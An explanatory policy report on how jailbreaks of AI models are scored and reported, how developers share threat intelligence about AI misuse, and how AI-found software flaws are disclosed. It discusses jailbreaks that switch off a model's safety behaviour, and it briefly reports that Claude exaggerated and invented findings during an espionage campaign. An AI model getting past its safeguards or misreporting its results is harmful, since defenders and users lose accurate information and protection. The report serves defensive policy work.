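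Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples at each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases, is rated CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

Anthropic's Log4Shell examples show how a jailbreak's level depends on the date. Suppose a jailbreak lets a model find only this flaw. In December 2021, the capability gain would have been substantial, but breadth would have been zero because the technique works on a single vulnerability, so the total might have looked modest. An assessor could then have raised the level, since Log4Shell was a new critical flaw in software that huge numbers of organisations ran. Scanners now detect the flaw, so the gain is zero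 and the same jailbreak is CJS-0, even if the model's answer is identical.

Amazon's bypass would probably also come out as CJS-0, provided that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

### Who scores, and against what

Capability gain matters so much to the assessment that the choice of baseline can decide the result. An assessor has to compare how reliably each model does a task, as well as whether it can do it at all. If a jailbroken Fable found a certain kind of flaw in 15 of 20 attempts and a public model found it in one, it would be misleading to say that both can find it. Anthropic's draft partly accounts for reliability by giving a lower score to techniques whose output an expert still has to sort through.

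A score also goes out of date. If open-weight models catch up in about six months, a jailbreak that is serious in June may be trivial by December. It is reasonable for the score to fall, but a developer who takes a long time to assess a report may assign a lower level as a result. Each score should therefore be published with the date of the report and the models the assessor used for comparison.

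The harder problem is that the developer does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand attack, which gives them a reason to understate a successful attack. In the experience of Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity of the jailbreaks and decide for themselves when to fix them. The rule against lowering a level doesn't solve this, because a developer can still underrate a jailbreak on each of the four axes.

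In June, Anthropic ran the tests that showed the bypass was minor, and then proposed a scale on which such tests are decisive. Its conclusion was probably correct, since Moussouris agreed and anyone with access to the report could repeat the comparison. But officials who already distrusted the company had little reason to take its word.

CNAS proposes that the government assess reported jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each one, try it on other developers' models and assess it on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of these overlap with Anthropic's axes. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth would be a useful addition because a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task could let a model run much of an attack without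 help.

Government assessors would have the opposite bias. An official who dismisses a jailbreak that later causes a disaster will get the blame, while one who overrates a harmless jailbreak mostly inconveniences other people. A sensible division of labour would have the developer score the jailbreak within hours, since it can reproduce and fix the problem fastest, and an independent body check any high or disputed score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a similar arrangement, in which researchers can appeal to an outside expert. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the developer would publish how often this happened.

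Resilient Cyber draws lessons for jailbreak scales from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's scale. For years, US government agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a method that considers more context. A jailbreak scale could fail in the same way if people decide how to respond from its score alone.

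Resilient Cyber also argues that a jailbreak's score should reflect where the model runs, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot matters less than a jailbroken agent that controls live systems. The model's location is most relevant when an outsider takes over an organisation's own agent, and much less relevant to the kind of misuse that worried officials in June, in which the model's user attacks somebody else.

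The scale seems to be turning into an industry standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. A shared standard should make scores easier to compare, but the forum belongs to the companies whose models it would grade. Resilient Cyber would prefer a broader body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, which is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project.

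### Matching the response to the severity

A score is useful only if it leads to a proportionate response. CNAS lists options for restricting a model in roughly increasing order of severity: patch the specific jailbreak, fix the safeguards more generally, limit access to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. The government can also help likely victims protect themselves, for example by strengthening hospital networks if a jailbreak makes attacks on them easier.

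In June the government imposed the last of the four restrictions without trying the other three, and the dispute ended with the first in place. Limiting access to verified users might have let defenders keep working in the meantime, though Anthropic would have needed a way to check nationality to comply with the directive. Anthropic has since set up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one being used to cripple a power grid.

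Developers of hosted models can fix many jailbreaks much faster than software maintainers can get a patch to all their users. When Anthropic updates a classifier on its own servers, for example, every customer gets the new version at once without installing anything.

### How outsiders report a bypass

Suppose that the hospital engineer finds that Fable will write exploits for her that it should refuse. What she can do about it depends on the developer and the subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described these routes in August:

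| Jailbreak | Who may report it | Payment | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, on Fable 5 | Anyone, through the reporting platform HackerOne | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models | Researchers whom the developer accepts | Bounty | Only with the developer's consent |
| Any, on models from Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI | No dedicated programme | None | No agreed terms |

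The cybersecurity programme, which Anthropic launched after the suspension, is the most open of these. The engineer doesn't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and she may report the same jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects. The weapons programmes' agreements don't clearly allow researchers to do that, so if a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the first company to receive the report may be the only one that learns of it.

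But she gets no money. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in an earlier bounty. It has argued that without well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, somebody might sell it to criminals instead. That argument applies equally to cybersecurity.

Other developers offer much less. Google told researchers that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak technique. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

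Just looking for jailbreaks may break a developer's usage rules, and the legal protection companies promise to people who report ordinary software flaws may not cover researchers who do this. Fear of lawsuits can also make developers reluctant to document a known risk, since the record might later help someone prove negligence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over much of this work. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would jointly fund the bounties and would have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

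Sending jailbreak reports to an independent organisation would remove the worst conflicts of interest, and it should help researchers who have no contacts at a developer. But an organisation that held unfixed jailbreaks for every leading model would attract thieves, so it would need very good security from the start. A small version already exists, though developers can still ignore the reports it sends them. In July researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988.

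### Early access and the licensing dispute

On 2 June, ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

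After the suspension, Anthropic expanded its commitments. When a model substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with them. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes, to provide computing power for government research, and to take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse that the order set up.

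Early access alone would not have prevented the dispute. The government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards and knew the release date. But it had not agreed with Anthropic on which findings would justify withdrawing the model, so a single report after the launch outweighed weeks of earlier testing.

Sources disagree about whether the framework is really voluntary. The text of the order supports the administration's position that it is, and no law requires a developer to seek approval. But an administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the government before release. Another person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now defy the White House. Lawfare reaches the same conclusion, and adds that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's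 request.

The critics seem to be right about the most capable models. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product within hours will treat a request as an order. The arrangement is in one respect worse than a formal licence, whose applicants can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration was still withholding the details.

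Anthropic doesn't object to the government having the power to stop a release, but it wants Congress to establish that power in law, with a transparent process based on technical facts and the same rules for every leading developer. CNAS proposes a more modest start that needs no new restrictions, with monthly meetings between officials and developers and a permanent process for handling reported jailbreaks.

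Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. That would be a serious loss, because developers see attempted bypasses of their own models long before officials do. A developer will be slower to report one it is unsure about if it expects to have 90 minutes to withdraw its product.

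## Sharing threat intelligence about AI misuse

Banning an attacker from an AI developer's service doesn't stop them from operating elsewhere. They still have their servers, stolen passwords and list of targets, and the targets may not know the attacker exists. Developers therefore also share threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and their traces that helps others detect them. Security companies have exchanged such information for decades. AI developers are newer to it, but they can see how attackers use their models, which other defenders can't.

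### What an AI provider can see

The victim of an attack sees its effects, such as a login at a strange hour or an unfamiliar file, but the provider of the attacker's AI model can see the preparation. The provider knows which accounts the attacker uses, how he pays, where he connects from and what he asks for, and his requests may name a target before he acts against it. Anthropic describes a similar advantage in detecting propaganda. A social network usually notices a campaign once the posts are circulating, while Anthropic may notice it during planning.

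A provider can also compare users and requests to detect misuse. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news websites to a single operator's account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how sustained activity led the company to detect a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state.

The provider's records can be misleading, however. During that campaign Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. A conversation may therefore describe a successful break-in that never happened, and often only the supposed victim can check.

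### What a provider misses

In its account of the campaign, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the attackers' use of Claude. Many attackers use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to prepare material for other companies' models. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that attackers may use different models at different stages. Each provider may then see only a harmless-looking part of the work.

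Attackers also switch services when one becomes difficult to misuse. According to Anthropic, researchers at Z.ai tried to copy Fable's security skills by distillation, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. Anthropic could track the switch only because Opus 4.6 is also its model.

When attackers run open-weight models themselves, investigators have to rely on traces in the victims' systems. In October 2025, the security company Volexity used such traces to conclude with high confidence that a group it was tracking used language models. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Volexity's reasons, which included the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns. Volexity stressed that no single piece of evidence was conclusive.

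Providers' reports therefore describe a skewed sample of attackers, those who chose a monitored service and got caught. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers had used Claude when they could have built something private. She said they may have wanted the publicity. A simpler possibility is that they wanted the best model.

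### From detection to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the company's work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The first lead may come from automated tools, staff who enforce the rules, outside partners or public sources. For example, Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. The researchers had studied the people involved, and Anthropic could match what they knew to an account.

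Investigators then work out what the attacker did and to whom. They may also try to identify the attacker, but a hospital can block a malicious server without knowing who runs it. Attribution matters more to police and governments, and it takes longer, so it shouldn't delay a warning.

The timing of a ban is harder to decide. Watching an attacker for another week may reveal more accounts and victims, and he will know from a ban that somebody has noticed him, but he can do a lot of damage in that week. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and kept investigating. This is probably the right default when a break-in is under way, because stopping the attacker matters more than learning everything about him.

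Stolen API keys complicate account bans. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on other people's keys, which made his requests look like theirs. Banning the key owners' accounts would have punished the victims of the theft. The provider has to cancel the stolen key, tell its owner about the theft, and warn them that the thief may have taken other things too.

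A provider can use what it learns from banned accounts to improve its own detection. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and then updated its classifiers and probes. It found that the most dangerous users stood out for how they organised models to carry out an attack, and no longer for their technical skill.

### Indicators of compromise and descriptions of behaviour

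An indicator of compromise is a specific trace that suggests an attacker has been in a system, such as a network address, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A security team can load a list of these into its tools and search for them automatically, so even a hospital with two security staff can use such a list.

Indicators go out of date because attackers can change them, and AI lets attackers do this faster. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Suppose a group replaces half its servers every two weeks. About 61% of the addresses on a list would still be in use after ten days, but only about 5% after two months. An old list is still useful for searching past records, since an address the group has abandoned can reveal an earlier break-in.

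A description of behaviour sets out an attacker's actions in order, such as taking over an employee's account, registering a new device to it and copying the whole mailbox. Attackers find it harder to change their habits than their addresses, so these descriptions stay useful for longer. But somebody has to turn them into a rule that detects the attacker without also raising an alarm when an employee registers a new phone. Many companies label behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that recipients can compare reports from different sources.

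### The Traffic Light Protocol

A sender often wants recipients to act on a warning without passing it to everybody. The Traffic Light Protocol, which the incident response association FIRST maintains, is a set of labels for this:

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
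| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A warning's label can affect whether it is useful. If a developer sends TLP:RED information to one engineer at a hospital, she can't forward it to the colleague who runs the firewall. TLP:AMBER+STRICT would let her share it with that colleague, but not with a clinic that relies on the hospital for its security. A developer can avoid some of these limits by splitting the warning in two, with the addresses to block under a less restrictive label and the evidence about the attacker under a stricter one.

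The labels depend on trust. They don't encrypt anything, and FIRST doesn't intend them to override freedom of information laws, so a public agency might have to release a document regardless of its label.

### Choosing who to tell

| Channel | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct notice to a victim | Details of an attack on that organisation | The victim may not believe it |
| Other AI developers | Signs of misuse and linked accounts | Privacy and competition law |
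| Sector sharing centres | Indicators and behaviour that threaten one industry | Organisations outside the centre may miss them |
| Government | Evidence that could support an arrest or a warning abroad | Companies worry about how officials will use it |
| Public reports | Behaviour, trends and older indicators | Attackers read them too |

Providers should usually notify victims first, because they may still have an intruder in their systems. A useful notice lists times, addresses and the systems the attacker mentioned, and marks which of these details the provider has confirmed. But an unexpected email from an AI company about stolen passwords looks a lot like a scam. Potential victims, such as hospitals, can help by publishing a security contact, and a provider can ask a government agency or information-sharing centre to vouch for the message.

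When one developer shares evidence of misuse, other developers can close accounts that the first can't see. Anthropic found that the operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversations with victims and other companies' models for the rest of the work. It shared its findings with those companies.

The Frontier Model Forum offers a more regular channel. It announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. No Chinese developer belonged to the forum at the time. Warnings shared only among members won't reach the companies behind the best open-weight models. Trust is also low, since Anthropic accuses several of those companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude.

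Most organisations will get warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects threat intelligence for one industry. Health-ISAC, for example, serves healthcare. Its staff can remove what doesn't concern hospitals and explain the rest, which helps a small team more than a long report from an AI company.

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The plan set no opening date. An AI-ISAC could combine reports from several developers and notice that one group was using all of their models. It would be less useful if it only forwarded warnings that Health-ISAC's members already receive.

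### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's best-known case involved nearly all these steps. In mid-September 2025 it detected the Chinese espionage campaign, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Over the next ten days it investigated the campaign's extent, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities. It confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, with people choosing the targets and approving the main steps.

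Anthropic published its report on 13 November, about two months after it detected the campaign. Critics quickly pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were ordinary ones that existing tools could detect, and that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Another researcher, quoted by The Stack, said such reports normally include domain names, file fingerprints, the tools the attackers used and advice for potential victims.

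Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. He told CyberScoop that Anthropic hadn't wanted to give them to the public.

The case for withholding the indicators was good in the first weeks, when publishing an address would mainly have alerted the attackers to stop using it. It was weaker by November, because Anthropic had banned the accounts and revealed in its published report that it had found the attackers. Organisations without a sharing agreement, such as a hospital, could still have used the indicators to search their old records. Because the indicators weren't published, they couldn't do this, and outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's conclusions.

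Verification mattered because the conclusions were disputed. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it traced the campaign to China, and that no government had publicly confirmed it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He offered no evidence that the campaign was invented, but a company that sells AI and lobbies on AI policy should expect such suspicion when it publishes claims without technical detail.

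Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often people had to step in, where the model made things up, and which tasks AI had really accelerated. In the long run, the answers would help defenders more than a list of addresses because they would show what an AI-run attack looks like and where it tends to fail, though some would also help future attackers.

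### What the 2026 reports gave defenders

Anthropic's September 2026 report is much more useful to a security team. For several cases, it lists network addresses, domains and the names of malware or mobile apps, and describes at length how each group worked. These details address much of Beaumont's criticism. Some of the indicators were already old when the report was published, including a proxy address that Anthropic had observed in April.

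It also contains advice that stays useful longer. Attackers stole AI keys from companies and ran their attacks at the victims' expense, so Anthropic recommends protecting those keys as carefully as any other production credentials. The hospital engineer could start the same day by checking which keys her organisation has and whether any appear in public code.

Anthropic leaves some details vague, probably deliberately. It describes a group in China, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a "major security product", which it doesn't name. Naming the product would have told other attackers where to look. But the product's users also need that information to protect themselves, so withholding the name makes sense only if the manufacturer knows about the flaws and is working on a fix.

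OpenAI's report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mainly covers scams and covert influence operations. These cases are useful to social networks, banks and the people scammers target, but less useful to somebody defending a hospital network. OpenAI's introduction to the report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), emphasises that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, so platforms outside the AI industry may be able to spot the same operations.

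Google has a wider view than either company because it also investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on the use of Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Google can therefore sometimes compare what attackers ask a model with what they do to a victim.

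The May report describes the first time Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw that has no patch yet) that it believes was built with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but early discovery "may have prevented that from happening", according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The case qualifies Saxe's observation in July that attackers were mainly using AI to speed up familiar methods.

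Microsoft's broader *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026. Its main recommendations, such as phishing-resistant logins and fewer unnecessary permissions, would be sensible even without AI. Microsoft also advises organisations to combine the signals from their email, devices, cloud services and user accounts, because an attack may be visible only when somebody compares them. A hospital that can't search all those records can make little use of an indicator from an AI company.

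Microsoft and Anthropic have also published reports on the same operation, which together give defenders a fuller account than either company could have written alone. Microsoft's July report described how attackers were stealing data from guests who used hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's September report linked this method to the Russian espionage group and described how the group had used AI to run its operations.

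### Why companies hold information back

Privacy is the most obvious obstacle to sharing. An attacker's conversations may contain victims' stolen records, and an account that appears to be the attacker's may belong to a customer whose key the attacker stole. Even a network address can count as personal data under European law, although the law recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process it. Developers can reduce the privacy risk by sharing addresses and summaries instead of conversations. They also have less to share when customers store their own records under systems such as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

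Competition law makes some developers cautious about sharing threat intelligence with each other. Warning other developers that an account has sent malware is fairly safe legally, but an agreement that every developer will refuse the same customer could look like a boycott, especially if the customer also competes with them. It is safer for each company to examine the evidence and decide for itself.

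Companies also risk being sued if they accuse the wrong person. Anthropic publicly named a French advertising agency as the operator of the 70 fake news sites, a claim it could defend only with solid evidence. A private warning carries less risk, but an inaccurate one can still lead another provider to suspend an innocent business.

Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information about misuse. A report on misuse shows customers that a developer monitors for it, but also that criminals found its model useful. A developer may not want to reveal how its detection works or admit that a competitor's safeguards are better. When Z.ai's researchers turned to an American rival of Anthropic because they thought its safeguards were weaker, Anthropic didn't name the rival. The rival needs to know, but publishing its name could attract other attackers.

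Any detail that helps defenders recognise an attack may also show the attackers how they were detected. The Russian group's automatic rebuilding of its malware suggests how quickly attackers could respond. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing new indicators privately and publishing them once they have lost most of their value for blocking attacks. Developers have more reason to keep their detection methods secret, since the same methods may work against many groups for years.

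### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main US law on the subject removes some of these obstacles. It lets companies voluntarily share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes a policy specialist's summary of the law's protections: limits on liability, an exemption from competition law, and a ban on regulators using the information for enforcement. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the government doesn't have to release shared information under freedom of information law, and that companies keep their legal privileges. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat.

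Congress wrote the Act years before anyone could use a chatbot to plan a scam or propaganda campaign, and it fits some kinds of AI misuse better than others. The address of a server that controls malware is plainly a cyber threat indicator. A set of prompts for writing romance scams or political propaganda probably isn't, so a developer that shares them may not be protected.

The law may also expire within days. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed until 12 November, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* explains. The lapse began shortly after Anthropic's ten-day investigation into espionage and ended the day before Anthropic published its report. It isn't publicly known whether the lapse affected what Anthropic shared privately.

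Congress has since extended the law for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. In early November, Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years but the Senate version would not. The Trump administration and 35 business groups want a long renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't agree to one without new limits on the agency CISA, whose past work on disinformation he considers a threat to free speech.

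If the Act lapses, sharing stays legal, but company lawyers become more careful. Denis Calderone, technology chief at the security firm Suzu Labs, told Alger that some organisations stopped sharing completely from the 2025 lapse until the protections returned. A developer that wants its warnings to continue should agree now with its regular partners on what they will still exchange without the Act. Warning a victim directly about an attack on its own systems should be the easiest kind of sharing to keep.

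### Finding out whether sharing helped

Anthropic's list of steps ends with sharing and doesn't include finding out what recipients did with the information. Without that, a developer can't tell how many attacks its warnings stopped. Nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen, so prevention is hard to establish even in a promising case, as Google's cautious "may have prevented" shows.

Recipients can still answer simpler questions, such as whether an indicator matched anything in their records, whether the match was a real intrusion, and whether they had already blocked it. Suppose a developer sends 100 addresses to 40 hospitals, and three hospitals find an intruder they had missed. Those three cases would be stronger evidence than many published reports. If the addresses mostly matched ordinary web services instead, the developer would know to check its next list more carefully.

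The hospitals need an easy way to reply. A small team won't fill in a long form during an incident, and it may not want an AI company to know about the break-in. Health-ISAC could collect the answers and pass on only the totals. It could also record when each hospital received the warning and when it acted, which would show whether the delay came from the developer, the sharing centre or the hospital.

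## Reporting vulnerabilities that AI finds

A report of a new vulnerability should at first go only to the people who can fix it, unlike a warning about an attacker, which should go to everyone he might attack. Researchers developed coordinated disclosure long before AI models could find flaws, and they assumed that a flaw would probably stay secret for months if its finder kept quiet. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, concluded that this is no longer true and announced shorter deadlines.

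### From a suspected flaw to a public advisory

The finder, the maintainer and sometimes an outside coordinator share the work:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw on a system she is allowed to test and notes which versions have it.
2. She works out who can fix it. If the flaw in the clinics' booking program comes from a component that another project wrote, that project has to repair it, and everyone who uses the component then needs the new version.
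3. She reports it privately. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), for example, the company prefers a vendor's security email address or GitHub's private reporting form, and avoids public bug trackers.
4. She and the maintainer agree a date for publication, or she states her deadline in the report.
5. The maintainer writes a patch or adapts one that the finder supplied, and the finder tests it. Project Zero (2019) has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability.
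6. A numbering authority gives the flaw a public identifier, its CVE number.
7. The maintainer releases the patch with an advisory, a short notice telling users which versions have the flaw and what to do.
8. The finder publishes the technical details, either immediately or after users have had time to install the patch.

A computer emergency response team, or CERT, can help if the finder gets stuck. Many countries have a national one. It can look for a working contact, pass messages between people who don't trust each other, and set one disclosure date for everybody when a flaw affects many products. It usually can't write the patch, and it can't make anyone install it.

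A CVE number lets a hospital's scanner, the maintainer's notes and a CERT's warning all refer to the same flaw. Large vendors often act as the numbering authority for their own products, and other authorities cover the rest. OpenAI generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. ENISA can now appoint numbering authorities too, and it appointed the company VulNow on 1 July, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). With two bodies overseeing authorities, one flaw could more easily get two numbers. An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) described a planned amendment to the US defence bill that would put the CVE programme under CISA, with a 15-member board.

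### What the developers' policies promise

The table compares OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days for reports sent before 2027; from 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others | None | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
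| Extension | 14 days if the maintainer asks and is making progress; more for unusually complex repairs | Case by case | None, apart from rare exceptions |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, and 7 more on request | May publish without consent; no set period | 7 days |
| Silent maintainer | Tries an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish, or tell a CERT or CISA | Publishes at the deadline |
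| Full technical details | Generally 30 days after a patch | No set period | At the deadline, even if the patch came much earlier |
| Human review | A security researcher generally confirms each finding | A security engineer reviews each report | Policy doesn't say |
| AI's part | Labels the report | May credit a system or agent | Policy doesn't say |

Google's AI bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero. A Google spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy said that the agent finds and reproduces each flaw by itself, and that a human expert checks it before Google reports it. According to Google Cloud, Big Sleep has its own public list of findings, so readers can tell that AI found them. Google's general disclosure policy gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, or 7 days if attackers are already exploiting it, and delays publication by up to 14 days if the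 vendor has scheduled a patch.

Human review saves maintainers from wasting time on false reports. Anthropic pays for some of this review by having outside security firms check Claude's findings and contact the maintainers, according to its *About this dashboard*. The exception is OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who have signed up. Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines don't apply to those findings, and Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic didn't say which deadline does.

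Labelling a report as AI-generated helps the maintainer judge how urgently to fix the flaw. If a model that anyone can use found it, many other people could soon find it too. The label would therefore be more useful if it named the model instead of only mentioning AI.

Anthropic's policy is unclear about when the company will release technical details. Anthropic promises to share details at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is first, but also says it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. It probably means that it will publish a short notice first and a full account later. In June, the security company VulnCheck complained that an earlier version of the policy also seemed to contradict itself.

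VulnCheck also found that Anthropic was missing its own 90-day deadline for publication. Ten unpublished findings had passed it, and 168 more would within a month. In November Anthropic was still holding overdue reports of serious flaws, and it gave the maintainers responsible another 30 days. Maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequences may not take the next one seriously. But publishing on time would have exposed users to attack when the maintainers of their programs had more reports than they could handle.

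OpenAI is the hardest of the three to predict. It usually asks for consent before publishing, which suits a volunteer who needs four months. But it may publish without consent if it thinks the maintainer is unlikely to act appropriately, and OpenAI decides what counts as appropriate. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that in October OpenAI added a five-stage plan for handling AI-found flaws, under which maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first.

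### Full disclosure, secrecy and deadlines

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to publish flaws at all. Supporters of full disclosure want the finder to publish everything immediately, so that users can protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature, and the vendor can't ignore the problem. But attackers learn about the flaw on the same day and may use it before anybody has a patch.

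Others prefer to keep flaws secret. A vendor may want to repair its product quietly, and an intelligence agency or a criminal may want to keep using the flaw. Secrecy works only while nobody else finds the flaw, and it keeps users from judging the danger.

Coordinated disclosure is the compromise, but it left open who sets the disclosure date. For more than a decade, the researchers who later joined Project Zero let vendors decide. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Google (2010) argued for a limit of about 60 days. After that, it thought, users were better off knowing enough to protect themselves. Google settled on 90 days in 2015, but Project Zero will move to 60 days in February, returning to the 2010 proposal.

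Disclosure deadlines seem to have led vendors to fix flaws promptly. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 84.5% of the flaws Project Zero reported within 90 days and another 12.4% during a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published only 60 of 1,927 flaws without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster than before. Project Zero is a famous team whose reports were mostly careful, and vendors sometimes prioritized them over other people's, so a lesser-known finder might have waited longer for fixes with the same deadline.

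In 2025 Project Zero started publicly naming the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of each report, without describing the flaw (Willis, 2025). For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists several flaws that it reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January. This notice lets companies that build on Apple's code prepare for an update. Security writer Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the practice in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

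Project Zero argued that attackers gain little from a hint that a named product has a flaw, because all complex software has flaws. That argument was more convincing when an expert needed several weeks to search a product. An attacker can now use a model to search the product, so the hint is more useful than it was in 2025.

### Simultaneous discovery

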